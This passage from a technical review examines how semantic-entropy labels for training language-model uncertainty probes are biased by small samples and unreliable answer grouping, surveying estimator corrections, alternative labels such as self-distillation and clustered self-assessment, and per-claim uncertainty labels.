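The reason is that normalization discards the information about how much probability the sample missed. The method adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, then rescales these totals to sum to one. Token probabilities did help in one way, by giving less weight to a very rare meaning that happened to appear in a small sample.

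A probe developer has access to the model's internals, including its token probabilities, and can therefore choose methods that use those probabilities better. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor et al., 2026) describes a method that adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers without rescaling them to sum to one. It assigns the remaining probability to unseen answers, which could have any meaning, and so divides it equally among the observed meanings and an extra category for everything else.

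In their example, a model is asked which monarch's coronation William Walton wrote a march for. The sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, but each answer's share of that total is the same in both. Ordinary semantic entropy is therefore identical in the two scenarios, while evidential semantic entropy is 1.83 bits in the first and 2.20 bits in the second.

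The method can also distinguish between questions whose sampled answers all agree. Asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B answered Charles Dickens every time (the correct answer is Wilkie Collins), and the unseen answers had a probability of 0.20. Asked for the term for an object's reflectivity, it correctly answered "albedo" every time, and the unseen answers had a probability of 0.10. Ordinary semantic entropy is 0 for both questions, while the evidential version gives 0.47 bits for the first and 0.28 for the second. Two examples are weak evidence, but the ecological correction cannot handle samples that all agree.

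Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, with five answers per question, the method detected wrong answers better than each of seven alternatives significantly more often than expected by chance. The margins were small. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy and 0.811 for the discrete version.

The method works only for short answers. A full sentence has so many possible wordings that each is improbable, so the leftover probability approaches one even if all the wordings mean the same thing. The method would therefore work in the original probe study's short-answer setting but fail in its long-answer setting.

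### Sampling more where the entropy is unclear

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a Bayesian prior over the probabilities of the meanings and update it with each answer. If there are K possible meanings and meaning j has appeared c_j times, the updated belief is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameters α + c_j. The constant α acts as a small number of imaginary answers added to each meaning's count, so an unseen meaning keeps some probability. The label is the average entropy under this belief.

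With two possible meanings and a prior of α = 1, ten answers that all agree give an estimate of 0.25 nats instead of 0, though a different prior would give a different estimate. The 0.25 estimate is much closer to the truth for a model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but further from it for a model that is completely certain.

The full method adds two refinements. First, a meaning must be at least as probable as the distinct answers already seen with that meaning combined, so token probabilities rule out some possible distributions over meanings. Second, because K is usually unknown, the method uses 200 training questions to estimate a prior over its values. The datasets contain 100 answers per question. If estimating the prior requires all of them, it takes 20,000 answers, as many as the original recipe needs to label 2,000 questions.

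The belief also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy still is. The adaptive version keeps sampling until this variance is low enough (the paper prints the stopping condition with the inequality reversed). A question with a clear answer may need only a few samples, leaving more for difficult ones. This version needed 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC at detecting wrong answers.

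The Bayesian estimate's advantage over the discrete one shrinks quickly as samples are added. With a fixed number of answers per question, the advantage averaged 0.071 AUROC over twelve combinations of model and dataset when there were two answers, and 0.016 when there were five. It is probably even smaller for labels made from ten answers. Adaptive sampling may still be worthwhile for labeling, because a developer working offline can wait for fifty answers to a difficult question, unlike a user.

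### A more accurate entropy is not always a better detector

Simulations avoid the problem of an uncertain reference because the experimenter chooses the true distribution. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared eight entropy estimators by drawing ten samples from each of 72 distributions with 2 to 50 categories and repeating this 1,000 times. The paper's own method estimates the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. It starts from a guess, calculates how much probability a sample of ten would be expected to miss if the guess were right, and adjusts the guess until the two agree. It then applies a Chao-Shen adjustment.

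The table gives the root-mean-square error for three families of distribution. In the steeper Zipf distribution, the rare categories are even rarer.

| Distribution | Categories | Usual estimate | Chao-Shen | SENECA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally likely | 2–10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| All equally likely | 20–50 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Zipf | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Zipf | 20–50 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
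| Steeper Zipf | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Steeper Zipf | 20–50 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

These results strongly support the claim that the usual estimate is poor when there are more meanings than samples. Correction has limits, because no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, and those with low bias tend to have high variance. Even with ten categories or fewer, the best estimators in the table are typically wrong by 0.25 to 0.33 nats, which is large compared with the cutoff of about 0.5 nats used in *KA2L*. SENECA also gives the same result as the usual estimate when all samples agree.

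On real language models, the differences between the alternative estimators nearly disappear. McCabe and Huang tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters on six datasets. Five alternative estimators, including SENECA and Chao-Shen, detected wrong answers better than the usual one, but their average AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a correction can change every score without changing the order much. In the two-meaning table above, the four outcomes are in the same order in both columns.

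Earlier experiments by McCabe and colleagues support the same conclusion. Chao-Shen with Good-Turing coverage was clearly more accurate than the usual estimate, but they could not distinguish the two when they ranked detectors. Their full correction, which adds the network count, did rank higher, but the network count alone ranked higher still. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from the entailment probabilities and little from removing bias.

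*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct conflict. Its estimator, SHADE, combines a more elaborate Good-Turing formula with a different network count. SHADE uses a smooth version of the larger count when the estimated coverage is low, and a weighted average otherwise. It then adds (k − 1)/(2N) for k observed meanings. This term resembles the entropy bias, but SHADE applies it to the number of meanings.

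With five answers per question, SHADE's count differed from the number of meanings found in 100 answers by 2.86 on average, compared with 4.18 for simple counting, and its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was higher (0.694 against 0.671). With ten answers, its count was still better (an error of 3.01 against 3.65), but its AUROC was lower than that of the usual entropy (0.694 against 0.705). The detection results need some caution because Pan and colleagues list "plugin" entropy and discrete semantic entropy as separate methods with different scores, although by their own definition these are the same calculation.

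The case against ten-sample labels is therefore strong for measuring entropy but much weaker for ranking answers by their risk of being wrong. A probe trained to predict the entropy itself would learn the full numerical error, but one trained on "high" and "low" labels could be affected much less, depending on how many questions the bias moves across the threshold between them.

### The right number of answers depends on the task

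Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that an estimate based on spectral clustering of answers converges with enough samples, but the user must first set or estimate the number of meanings. The guarantee also weakens as the rarest meaning becomes less likely, so it provides little assurance at ten samples.

The estimate rises as more answers are sampled, but eventually stops. On the question-answering datasets of McCabe and colleagues, the first ten answers added the most information about the distribution, each further batch of ten added less, and the gain leveled off well before 100. But in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the number of meanings kept growing, and samples of 50 missed about 1.5 of the meanings found in 100.

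Programming tasks need more samples. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write programs for 175 competition problems and grouped the programs by behavior. Average entropy rose from 1.22 with five programs per problem to 2.23 with 30, then rose more slowly up to 50, the largest number they tried. They chose 30 to balance precision and cost. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum entropy with five programs is 1.61, so many of the problems must have been close to it.

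A follow-up with newer models, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also uses 30 samples per task. In one of its examples, Qwen3.6-Flash translates a programming task into formal logic. The most common translation is wrong and appears 8 times in 30, while the correct one appears 5 times. If these shares are the true probabilities, ten samples would miss the correct translation about 16% of the time.

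Ten answers can be adequate for one task and far too few for another, even with the same model. Gemma-3-12B had a squared error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, where McCabe and colleagues supplied supporting passages, and 1.79 on BioASQ. Before labeling a whole dataset, a developer could check whether ten is enough by drawing 50 or 100 answers for each question in a small random subset and plotting the estimate against the number of answers. If the estimate is still rising at ten answers, the labels will be too low.

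None of the papers that propose these estimators uses them to label training data for a probe. Ciosek and colleagues note that their method could be combined with entropy probes but do not try it. The simpler corrections, Good-Turing and Chao-Shen, need only the group sizes, so anyone who kept those from an earlier study could recompute every label and retrain the probe without generating new answers.

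## The case for replacing the entropy label

The standard recipe reduces even a perfectly corrected entropy to a single "high" or "low" label. The developer generates ten or more answers per question and keeps at most one bit of information from them. If the answers contain more that a probe could learn, a richer label should produce a better probe from the same samples.

Thresholding entropy discards how much the sampled answers vary. With a cut at 0.5 nats, as in *KA2L*, a question whose ten answers split 8/2 (0.50 nats) gets the same "high" label as one with ten different answers (2.30 nats). Entropy loses information even before the threshold, because it describes the question and not the answer the user sees. A 7/2/1 split gives 0.80 nats whether the model's main answer belongs to the group of seven or is the single outlier. Entropy also treats all differences in meaning alike, so confusing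 two neighboring towns counts as much as confusing a town with a year.

### Learning the distribution of answers

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, a team at the University of Oxford trains a small network to predict the whole distribution of answers. Distillation means training a cheap model (the student) to reproduce the output of an expensive process (the teacher), which here is repeated sampling. It works as follows:

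1. The language model answers each of 4,000 TriviaQA questions 32 times at temperature 1. The developer also stores the hidden state h of the question's last token at one layer.
2. EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, converts each answer into 128 numbers. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, reduces these to 16.
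3. A mixture density network reads h and outputs a probability density over the 16-dimensional space. The density is a weighted sum of up to ten Gaussians (bell curves): q(z|h) = Σ π_k(h) N(z; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h)). The network computes every weight π, center μ and width σ from h.
4. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log q(z|h) over all the sampled answers. This is maximum likelihood, which rewards the network for putting high density where the answers fell.

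The training target requires no entailment model or threshold. The Oxford team still used both in a small part of their experiments, because they chose the layer with ordinary entropy probes.

The uncertainty score is the density's Rényi-2 entropy,

H₂ = −log ∫ q(z|h)² dz.

The integral is large when two independent draws from the distribution tend to land close together. For a mixture of Gaussians it has an exact formula,

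H₂ = −log Σ_i Σ_j π_i π_j N(μ_i; μ_j, σ_i² + σ_j²),

so the score takes almost no computation. The ordinary entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula in general.

For separate meanings instead of a continuous space, the same quantity is −log Σ p². The sotorasib probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.62 nats. Squaring makes rare meanings nearly irrelevant. Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% of the time. Its Rényi-2 entropy is 0.20 if the remaining 10% is one wrong answer and 0.21 if it is spread evenly over a hundred. Ordinary entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.79. The Rényi-2 score is much less affected by the rare meanings that small samples miss, but it barely distinguishes these two cases.

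In 16 dimensions, the score depends strongly on the widths of the Gaussians. Making every Gaussian 10% wider in each direction adds 16 × ln 1.1, or about 1.5 nats. Replacing one answer with four equally likely, well-separated answers adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. Small variations in wording could therefore raise the score as much as real disagreement does.

### Does the richer target detect more errors?

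The Oxford team tested seven open models with three to eight billion parameters on TriviaQA and on exam questions from MMLU, asked without their multiple-choice options. The averages for detecting wrong answers were:

| Method | Samples for each user query? | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy probe | No | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Entropy probe | No | 0.759 | 0.628 |
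| Semantic Self-Distillation | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | Yes | 0.699 | 0.647 |

The entropy probe predicted errors better than the new student for all seven models on TriviaQA and for four of the seven on MMLU. The probe is linear and was trained on one bit per question, while the student is a network trained on 32 embedded answers per question. This is strong evidence that a richer target doesn't automatically give a better error detector.

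Much of the loss seems to come from the embeddings. The Oxford team's teacher signal is the standard deviation of the 32 embedded answers, shown in the last row of the table. Even without a student, it scored 0.105 below semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Keeping all 128 numbers raised the score to 0.757, so compression to 16 accounts for a little over half of that gap. The rest must come from the embeddings themselves or from using their standard deviation. Embeddings could fail on answers such as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which differ by one letter and probably lie close together, though only one is the target of the drug.

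On TriviaQA, the student had a higher AUROC than its teacher for four of the seven models and a higher AUPRC for all seven. Its AUPRC averaged 0.607, against the teacher's 0.558. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight than AUROC to whether the answers ranked as riskiest are wrong.

The Oxford team attribute this partly to smoothing. If all 32 answers are identical, the teacher's spread is zero even when the answer is wrong. The student learns one continuous function from many questions, so it can still give a higher score to a question whose hidden state resembles those of uncertain questions. If this is right, the student helps when all the samples agree, which corrections based on group sizes cannot do. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately on questions with unanimous answers.

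The student may also have outperformed the teacher because compression had weakened the teacher. With 128 numbers, the teacher reached 0.757 and the best students only 0.703. Even with 16, only one of the student's four AUROC leads was large (0.737 against 0.666, for Llama 3.2 3B). The other three were between 0.006 and 0.024, and each score has a standard error of about 0.017. The student's figures also come from the best network configuration for each model, while the average over all configurations was about 0.66. On MMLU, the student had the higher AUROC for only one model.

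### What limits the student

The Oxford team measured each student's fidelity to its teacher as the rank correlation between the student's entropy and the teacher's spread over 1,000 test questions. Fidelity averaged 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Across models and configurations, higher fidelity tended to accompany better error detection, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between fidelity and AUROC. The team recommend checking fidelity on held-out questions before using a student. This check requires more sampling but no answer key.

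Larger networks hardly helped. Going from one Gaussian to ten raised the average AUROC from 0.648 to 0.666, and extra width or depth made almost no difference. The best student overall, which was for Ministral 8B, used a single Gaussian, so it measured only how widely the answers spread and could not represent separate meanings.

The team conclude that the hidden state they used contains too little information. This cannot be the full explanation, because the entropy probe also used a hidden state at the end of the question and detected errors better. Joining the hidden states of the last three layers raised the average AUROC by 0.018 for Ministral 8B and 0.014 for Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it by 0.032 for Qwen3 4B, probably because 4,000 questions are too few for the larger input.

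The appendix varies embedding size and network size, but not the number of answers or the number of training questions. The team leaves both to future work, so nobody knows yet whether the method needs 32 answers or whether more questions would close the gap with the entropy probe. The method already uses 128,000 sampled answers, more than six times as many as the original recipe.

The student transferred fairly well between datasets. Training on the other dataset lowered AUROC by an average of 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU across the three models tested. The team did not run the entropy probe in the same test, so they cannot say whether the richer target transfers better.

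A predicted distribution can also be used to score any answer, by embedding the answer and looking up its density. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, the density distinguished the model's answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of at least 0.94. That could catch a corrupted cache that returns the wrong stored answer, but random answers are easy to reject. The density was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.62). When used to choose among the four options of MMLU questions, it was right 29% to 36% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

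### Asking the model to choose among its own answers

Clustered Self-Assessment, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses sampled answers to build a multiple-choice question. The model first generates its main answer, then several more at a temperature of 0.5. An entailment model groups the answers, and each group becomes one option, with "None of the above" always last. The confidence score is the probability the model then assigns to the letter of its main answer.

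In the sotorasib example, the options would be G12C, G12D, G12V and "None of the above". If the main answer is G12C, its score is the probability the model gives to that letter, such as 0.8. The question does not include how often each answer was sampled, such as seven times for G12C and once for G12V, so sampling only has to find the plausible alternatives. This avoids the bias of ten-sample entropy, though a missing alternative can still make the main answer seem more certain.

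The score can also reflect doubt when all the sampled answers agree, because the model can still choose "None of the above" even though entropy is zero. Cao and colleagues did not test unanimous errors separately, so it is unclear how often this helps.

As a detector that samples for every query, the method worked very well. They tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

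| Extra answers per question | Clustered Self-Assessment, TriviaQA AUROC | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.915–0.933 | 0.748–0.839 |
| 16 | 0.926–0.941 | 0.845–0.875 |

Two extra answers worked almost as well as 16, which suggests that a developer could make these labels with far less sampling. However, Cao and colleagues did not train a probe on labels made from only two extra answers.

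The method still depends on semantic clustering. With eight extra answers and no grouping, the AUROC fell by between 0.016 and 0.066 on TriviaQA and by between 0.055 and 0.111 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open. Without grouping, different wordings of one answer count as separate options and split the model's probability. The grouping rule is looser than the usual one because two answers can share a group if the entailment model finds no contradiction between them. "1998" and "1 October 1998" should therefore count as one answer, which avoids the needless split that Farquhar and colleagues found.

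The order of the options is a new source of error. Reversing or shuffling them usually changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, but reversing them lowered it by 0.024 for the largest Gemma model on Natural Questions. AUROC measures the ranking as a whole, so the labels of individual questions may change more.

### Training a probe on the soft label

Cao and colleagues also used the score as a training label for a logistic regression on hidden states. One version labeled a question 1 if its score was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The other kept the score s as a soft label, for which the usual loss is

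−[s log ŝ + (1 − s) log(1 − ŝ)],

where ŝ is the probe's prediction. This has the same effect as the duplicated training examples of Kadavath and colleagues, except that their labels came from an answer key.

The probes were trained on 70% of TriviaQA and tested on the remaining 30% and on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the soft-label probe performed about as well as an accuracy probe. On Natural Questions, it clearly beat both the accuracy and entropy probes. This is the most promising probe result among the proposed replacements because the soft label, like the entropy label, comes from the model's own answers and needs no answer key.

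The case for replacing the entropy label needs some caution, because Cao and colleagues present the probe results as graphs without exact values, and their main comparison uses the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). An entropy probe predicts the probability that entropy is high, not the probability of an error. It can rank answers well and still have a poor Brier score, so AUROC, which measures only ranking, is the fairer comparison.

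The experiment also changes both what the label measures and whether it has a threshold. A probe trained on the numerical entropy would separate the two effects, but neither Cao and colleagues nor the Oxford team included one. The advantage over the entropy probe may therefore come mainly from asking the model to assess its own answer, and little from using a soft label.

Self-assessment can also reproduce the model's overconfidence. If the model assigns high confidence to a false answer, it will probably choose that answer again, and the probe will learn to score it as reliable. The experiments included versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 without chat training, so the results may not apply to the versions most people use.

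### Labels for individual claims

A single label is especially crude for long answers, which may contain both well-known facts and guesses. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, give every claim its own label. The model writes one main response and 20 sampled ones at temperature 1. A language model acting as judge splits the main response into claims and decides whether each sampled response supports, contradicts or omits each claim. The label is

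u = contradictions / (contradictions + supports).

If 12 responses support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 omit it, u is 3/15, or 0.2. The method does not require grouping whole answers or choosing a threshold.

The labels agreed reasonably well with human judgment. Five annotators judged 2,000 claims, and labels thresholded at 0.5 matched their verdicts 89.4% of the time, though calling every claim correct would have matched about 81%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.618. The share of claims that the annotators judged wrong rose from 5.8% in the lowest range of labels to 87.6% in the highest.

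Zhang and colleagues trained a network of about 25 million parameters on roughly 256,000 labeled claims. It finds the claims in a response and estimates u for each from hidden states in one pass. For Qwen3-14B, discarding the 20% of claims the network rated most uncertain cut the human-judged error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%. This is better evidence than a high AUROC against sampled labels, because the network was not trained on the human judgments.

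Most of the labels were close to 0 or 1, so a threshold would have changed many of them only slightly. The network predicts a mixture of three Beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) because the mixture can peak at both ends. It lowered the average error in predicting u to 0.116, from 0.144 with a single Beta distribution. The network was not compared with one trained on binary claim labels, so the benefit of the soft label itself is unknown here too.

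The label u is less reliable when many responses omit a claim. One wrong verdict from the judge changes u by 0.05 if all 20 responses take a position on the claim, but by 0.25 if only four do. Zhang and colleagues drop claims that no sampled response addresses. An invented detail may well appear in only one response, so this rule could remove some of the most arbitrary claims from the training set.

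### Changing the model itself

All these methods leave the language model unchanged, but others fine-tune it to report a distribution directly. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) samples many solutions to a mathematics problem and groups those with the same final answer. It keeps the most frequent answers, along with each one's share of the samples, and groups the rest as "others". It then trains the model to write several solutions in one response, while a small added network assigns a probability to each.

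Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained Qwen3-8B had an error of 8.1 percentage points with one response per problem. The original model had an error of 9.5 points with three separately sampled answers per problem and 4.3 with a hundred. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy. The trained model's three best-ranked answers included a correct one for 82.8% of problems, while the original solved 84.6% with a single answer.

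Across eight models, Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of the most common answer soon stopped improving with more samples, while the calibration of the full distribution kept improving. A label that keeps the whole distribution can therefore use samples that a majority vote would not need, which may increase the cost of sampling.

*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also starts from the share of sampled answers with each meaning. Because these shares may not be reliable probabilities, it corrects them using held-out questions before teaching the model to express its confidence. That correction requires known answers, so the method loses one of the main advantages of entropy labels.

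*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) distills a different kind of sampling. Its teachers either classify a text under many differently worded prompts or repeat the classification with slightly different model weights. The student, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both the average class probabilities and how much the teacher's predictions vary. With two classes, parameters of (50, 50) and (2, 2) both give each class an average probability of 50%, but nearly all predictions are close to 50% in the first case, while they vary widely in the second.

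The student was 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher that used many prompts, and usually about as accurate. Its calibration error was lower than that teacher's on Yahoo questions (0.042 versus 0.194) but higher on YouTube comments (0.097 versus 0.031). The student's formula keeps every Dirichlet parameter above 1, which rules out separate peaks at opposite extremes. The student therefore cannot represent a teacher whose predictions split between two confident, opposite verdicts.

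A Dirichlet distribution needs a fixed list of classes, which is the main obstacle to using it for open questions. Every review can be classed as "positive" or "negative", but answers to a question about sotorasib fall into different meaning groups from answers to a question about France. The Oxford team avoid this problem by placing all answers in one embedding space.

### Choosing a replacement

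Each replacement removes some sources of label noise and adds others:

| Method | What it removes | What it still needs | Main new source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* | Entailment and the threshold | An embedding model | Different facts with similar embeddings |
| Cao and colleagues, soft label | Answer counts and the threshold | Semantic clustering | The model's overconfidence |
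| Zhang and colleagues | Grouping of whole answers and the threshold | A judge for every claim | Claims that few samples mention |
| Zhao and colleagues | The threshold | Matching of final answers, fine-tuning | Changes to the model's own answers |
| Nemani and colleagues | Grouping and the threshold | Fixed classes, fine-tuning | Uneven calibration |

For short factual questions, the soft label of Cao and colleagues seems the best replacement, provided that the grouping is good enough. Semantic Self-Distillation makes sense mainly when a developer also wants to check specific answers against the predicted distribution. For long responses, claim labels are more useful than either, but they require far more judging. Checking 256,000 claims against 20 responses each takes about five million verdicts.

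A developer can choose the label after sampling. The same stored answers, which may be left over from reinforcement learning, can supply an entropy, a set of embeddings and the options for a multiple-choice question. Only the multiple-choice question requires another call to the language model, which generates a single token. Training one probe on each label and testing the probes on a few hundred questions with known answers would show which label works best for that model and task.

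## Whether the grouping of answers by meaning can be trusted

Entropy labels and the multiple-choice label of Cao and colleagues both depend on a model's judgments about which answers mean the same thing. For short answers, these judgments mostly match those of humans, but one misplaced answer out of ten can change the entropy by about 0.3 nats. Misplaced answers are probably more common when the answers are long.

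### The greedy algorithm

The usual method comes from Kuhn and colleagues. It is greedy, meaning that it places each answer once and never revises the placement:

1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The entailment model compares the next answer with the first member of an existing group. It checks whether the old answer implies the new one, and whether the new one implies the old.
3. If both are true, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise the algorithm tries the next group.
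4. An answer that matches no group starts its own.

The developer puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about the capital of France.

The published pseudocode omits the instruction to stop after a match. Followed literally, it would start a new group for every answer, even one that has just joined an existing group. *Cleanse* (Joo and Cho, 2025) reprints the pseudocode with the same omission, so anyone implementing the method from either paper needs to add the missing step.

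Comparing an answer with only one member of each group assumes that equivalence is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Equivalence in meaning is transitive, but an entailment model's classifications of it are not always. For the question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, a model that is insensitive to small differences in precision might classify "1 October 1998" and "October 1998" as equivalent, and also "October 1998" and "1998", but not "1 October 1998" and "1998".

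If "October 1998" comes first, the other two answers join it and the entropy is 0. In the other four of the six possible orders, the algorithm makes two groups and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Order can also matter with ten answers. If four give the full date, two give the month and year, and four give only the year, there is a 20% chance that a month-and-year answer comes first and the entropy is 0. Otherwise the groups split 6/4 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. *KA2L* uses a cutoff of about 0.5 nats, so the label would depend on which answer the model gave first.

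Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the groups can depend on the order of the answers. They did not find this a noticeable problem, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs, but they do not report how many questions it affected. A developer can measure the effect by shuffling the answers, grouping them again and counting the labels that change.

Variants of the algorithm add their own problems. *Propaganda AI* (2025), an analysis of semantic divergence in language models, takes each ungrouped answer in turn and compares it with all later ones. Its pseudocode does not check whether a later answer already has a group, so a second match can move an answer out of its first group. It also treats any reply from the judging model that contains the word "entailment" as a yes, which would include "no entailment".

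### Strict and loose rules

The strict rule groups two answers only if each implies the other, so it separates "1 October 1998" from "1998", which does not imply a particular day. The looser rule of Cao and colleagues requires only that the answers not contradict each other, so it groups these two together.

The looser rule can fail badly on other questions. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked for the function of the protein STARD10. One answer gave it a role in the cell's skeleton, another in genetic recombination, and a third in fat metabolism. The model was clearly guessing, but a protein could have all three functions, so the answers don't contradict each other. A rule that separates only contradictory answers could put them in one group and give the question an entropy of zero.

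Entailment models do not apply the strict rule consistently either. In the same set of examples, the method grouped "the industrial sector" with "the heavy industrial sector" but separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although in both pairs one answer is just more specific than the other.

No rule for grouping answers works for every question, because how precise an answer must be depends on why someone is asking. The year is probably enough for a question about a television service, but not for one about a filing deadline.

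### How well automatic grouping matches human grouping

Developers can use three types of tool to compare answers. A DeBERTa-type entailment model is a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A prompted language model gets the question and two answers, and replies with one of the same labels. A clustering algorithm groups answers whose embeddings are close together.

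Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa model against 300 hand-labeled examples from each of two datasets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, whose questions are about a supporting passage. At a temperature of 1.5, its accuracy on 100 examples fell to 61%, because many answers were nonsensical combinations of words.

An accuracy of 92.7% can still produce many wrong labels. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the algorithm has to make nine correct comparisons to keep them together. If each comparison were independently right 92.7% of the time, all nine would be right only about half the time (0.927 to the ninth power is 0.51). The real figure should be higher, since many of the answers will be identical word for word, but a model that is certain of its answer can still get a label above zero.

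Farquhar and colleagues compared the judgments of entailment models and prompted language models with those of human raters. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with the raters' and led to good error detection.

McCabe and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer each of the 131 POTATO questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs for which each method matched this person's judgment of whether the two answers belonged together. The embedding methods with a radius use DBSCAN, which links answers whose embeddings lie within that radius of each other, while HDBSCAN adapts to the density of the embeddings.

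| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The small entailment model did at least as well as the prompted language model on this measure. But for questions with several meanings, the prompted model scored higher on normalized mutual information (0.72 against 0.64), which measures how much can be inferred about one grouping from the other, so neither is clearly the better choice. Embeddings came close at a small radius, but a developer would need some human-sorted answers to choose the radius.

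In the sotorasib example, the ten answers make 45 pairs. Wrongly splitting one answer from the group of seven changes six of those pairs, which lowers agreement to 0.87 and raises the entropy by 0.29 nats. An average agreement of 0.85 is roughly what one such mistake per question would produce.

These figures come from only one annotator, so we can't know how often two people would agree. The questions are also unusual, because each was designed to have several correct answers. In the last column, agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.76 at the largest radius. This is odd, because a larger radius should merge more answers, which should help when all of them mean the same thing. McCabe and colleagues do not explain the drop.

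Joo and Cho compared four entailment models without human labels. Their uncertainty score is the share of the total similarity between answers that comes from pairs in the same group. Changing the entailment model changed the AUROC by at most 1.7 points, and a model with only 184 million parameters was best or tied for best in seven of eight settings. But individual labels can change even when the AUROC is stable, because the number of groups was more sensitive to the choice of entailment model. For Mistral-7B on SQuAD, wrong answers had 1.59 to 1.92 more groups on average than right ones, depending on the model used.

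Some studies have a model judge its own answers. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered questions about medical images 15 times and then judged which answers implied each other. This is convenient, but a model's errors in answering and in judging may be related. A model that fails to distinguish two diagnoses might alternate between them in its answers and then judge them equivalent, which would hide the uncertainty.

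### False splits and false merges

A false split puts answers with one meaning into separate groups and raises the entropy. If a group with share p breaks into parts a and b, the increase is

−a ln(a/p) − b ln(b/p).

A false merge lowers the entropy by as much as splitting the merged group would raise it. Both kinds of error can be large. Splitting the seven G12C answers into groups of four and three raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28 nats, while merging G12C with G12D lowers it from 0.80 to 0.33.

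Grouping errors can only raise the entropy label when all ten sampled answers mean the same thing, since the answers can be wrongly split but not wrongly merged, and can only lower it when all ten differ in meaning. These errors therefore tend to push labels toward the middle and make certain and uncertain questions harder to tell apart.

McCabe and colleagues note that false splits can offset the downward bias in entropy estimates from small samples. This may bring the average label closer to the true average, but it doesn't correct the individual labels. A question whose answers always have one meaning has no sampling bias to offset, so a single false split only adds error, raising its estimated entropy from 0 to 0.33. When a model spreads its guesses over many rare answers, most of the missing entropy comes from meanings that never appeared in the sample, and splitting the observed groups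 doesn't recover those meanings.

A developer who checks the grouping by hand should count splits and merges separately, because overall accuracy does not show in which direction the labels are wrong.

### Longer answers form more groups

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and number of groups for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. These were still short answers, at most about 14 words on average. Their graph shows the average number of groups for each range of lengths. If they computed the correlation from those averages, the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker.

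False splits are a plausible cause. The strict rule separates two answers if a detail appears in only one of them, so each extra detail makes a split more likely. But a model may also write longer answers to questions it is less sure about, or to questions that allow more answers. Telling these explanations apart would require human groupings of short and long answers, which Nguyen and colleagues did not collect.

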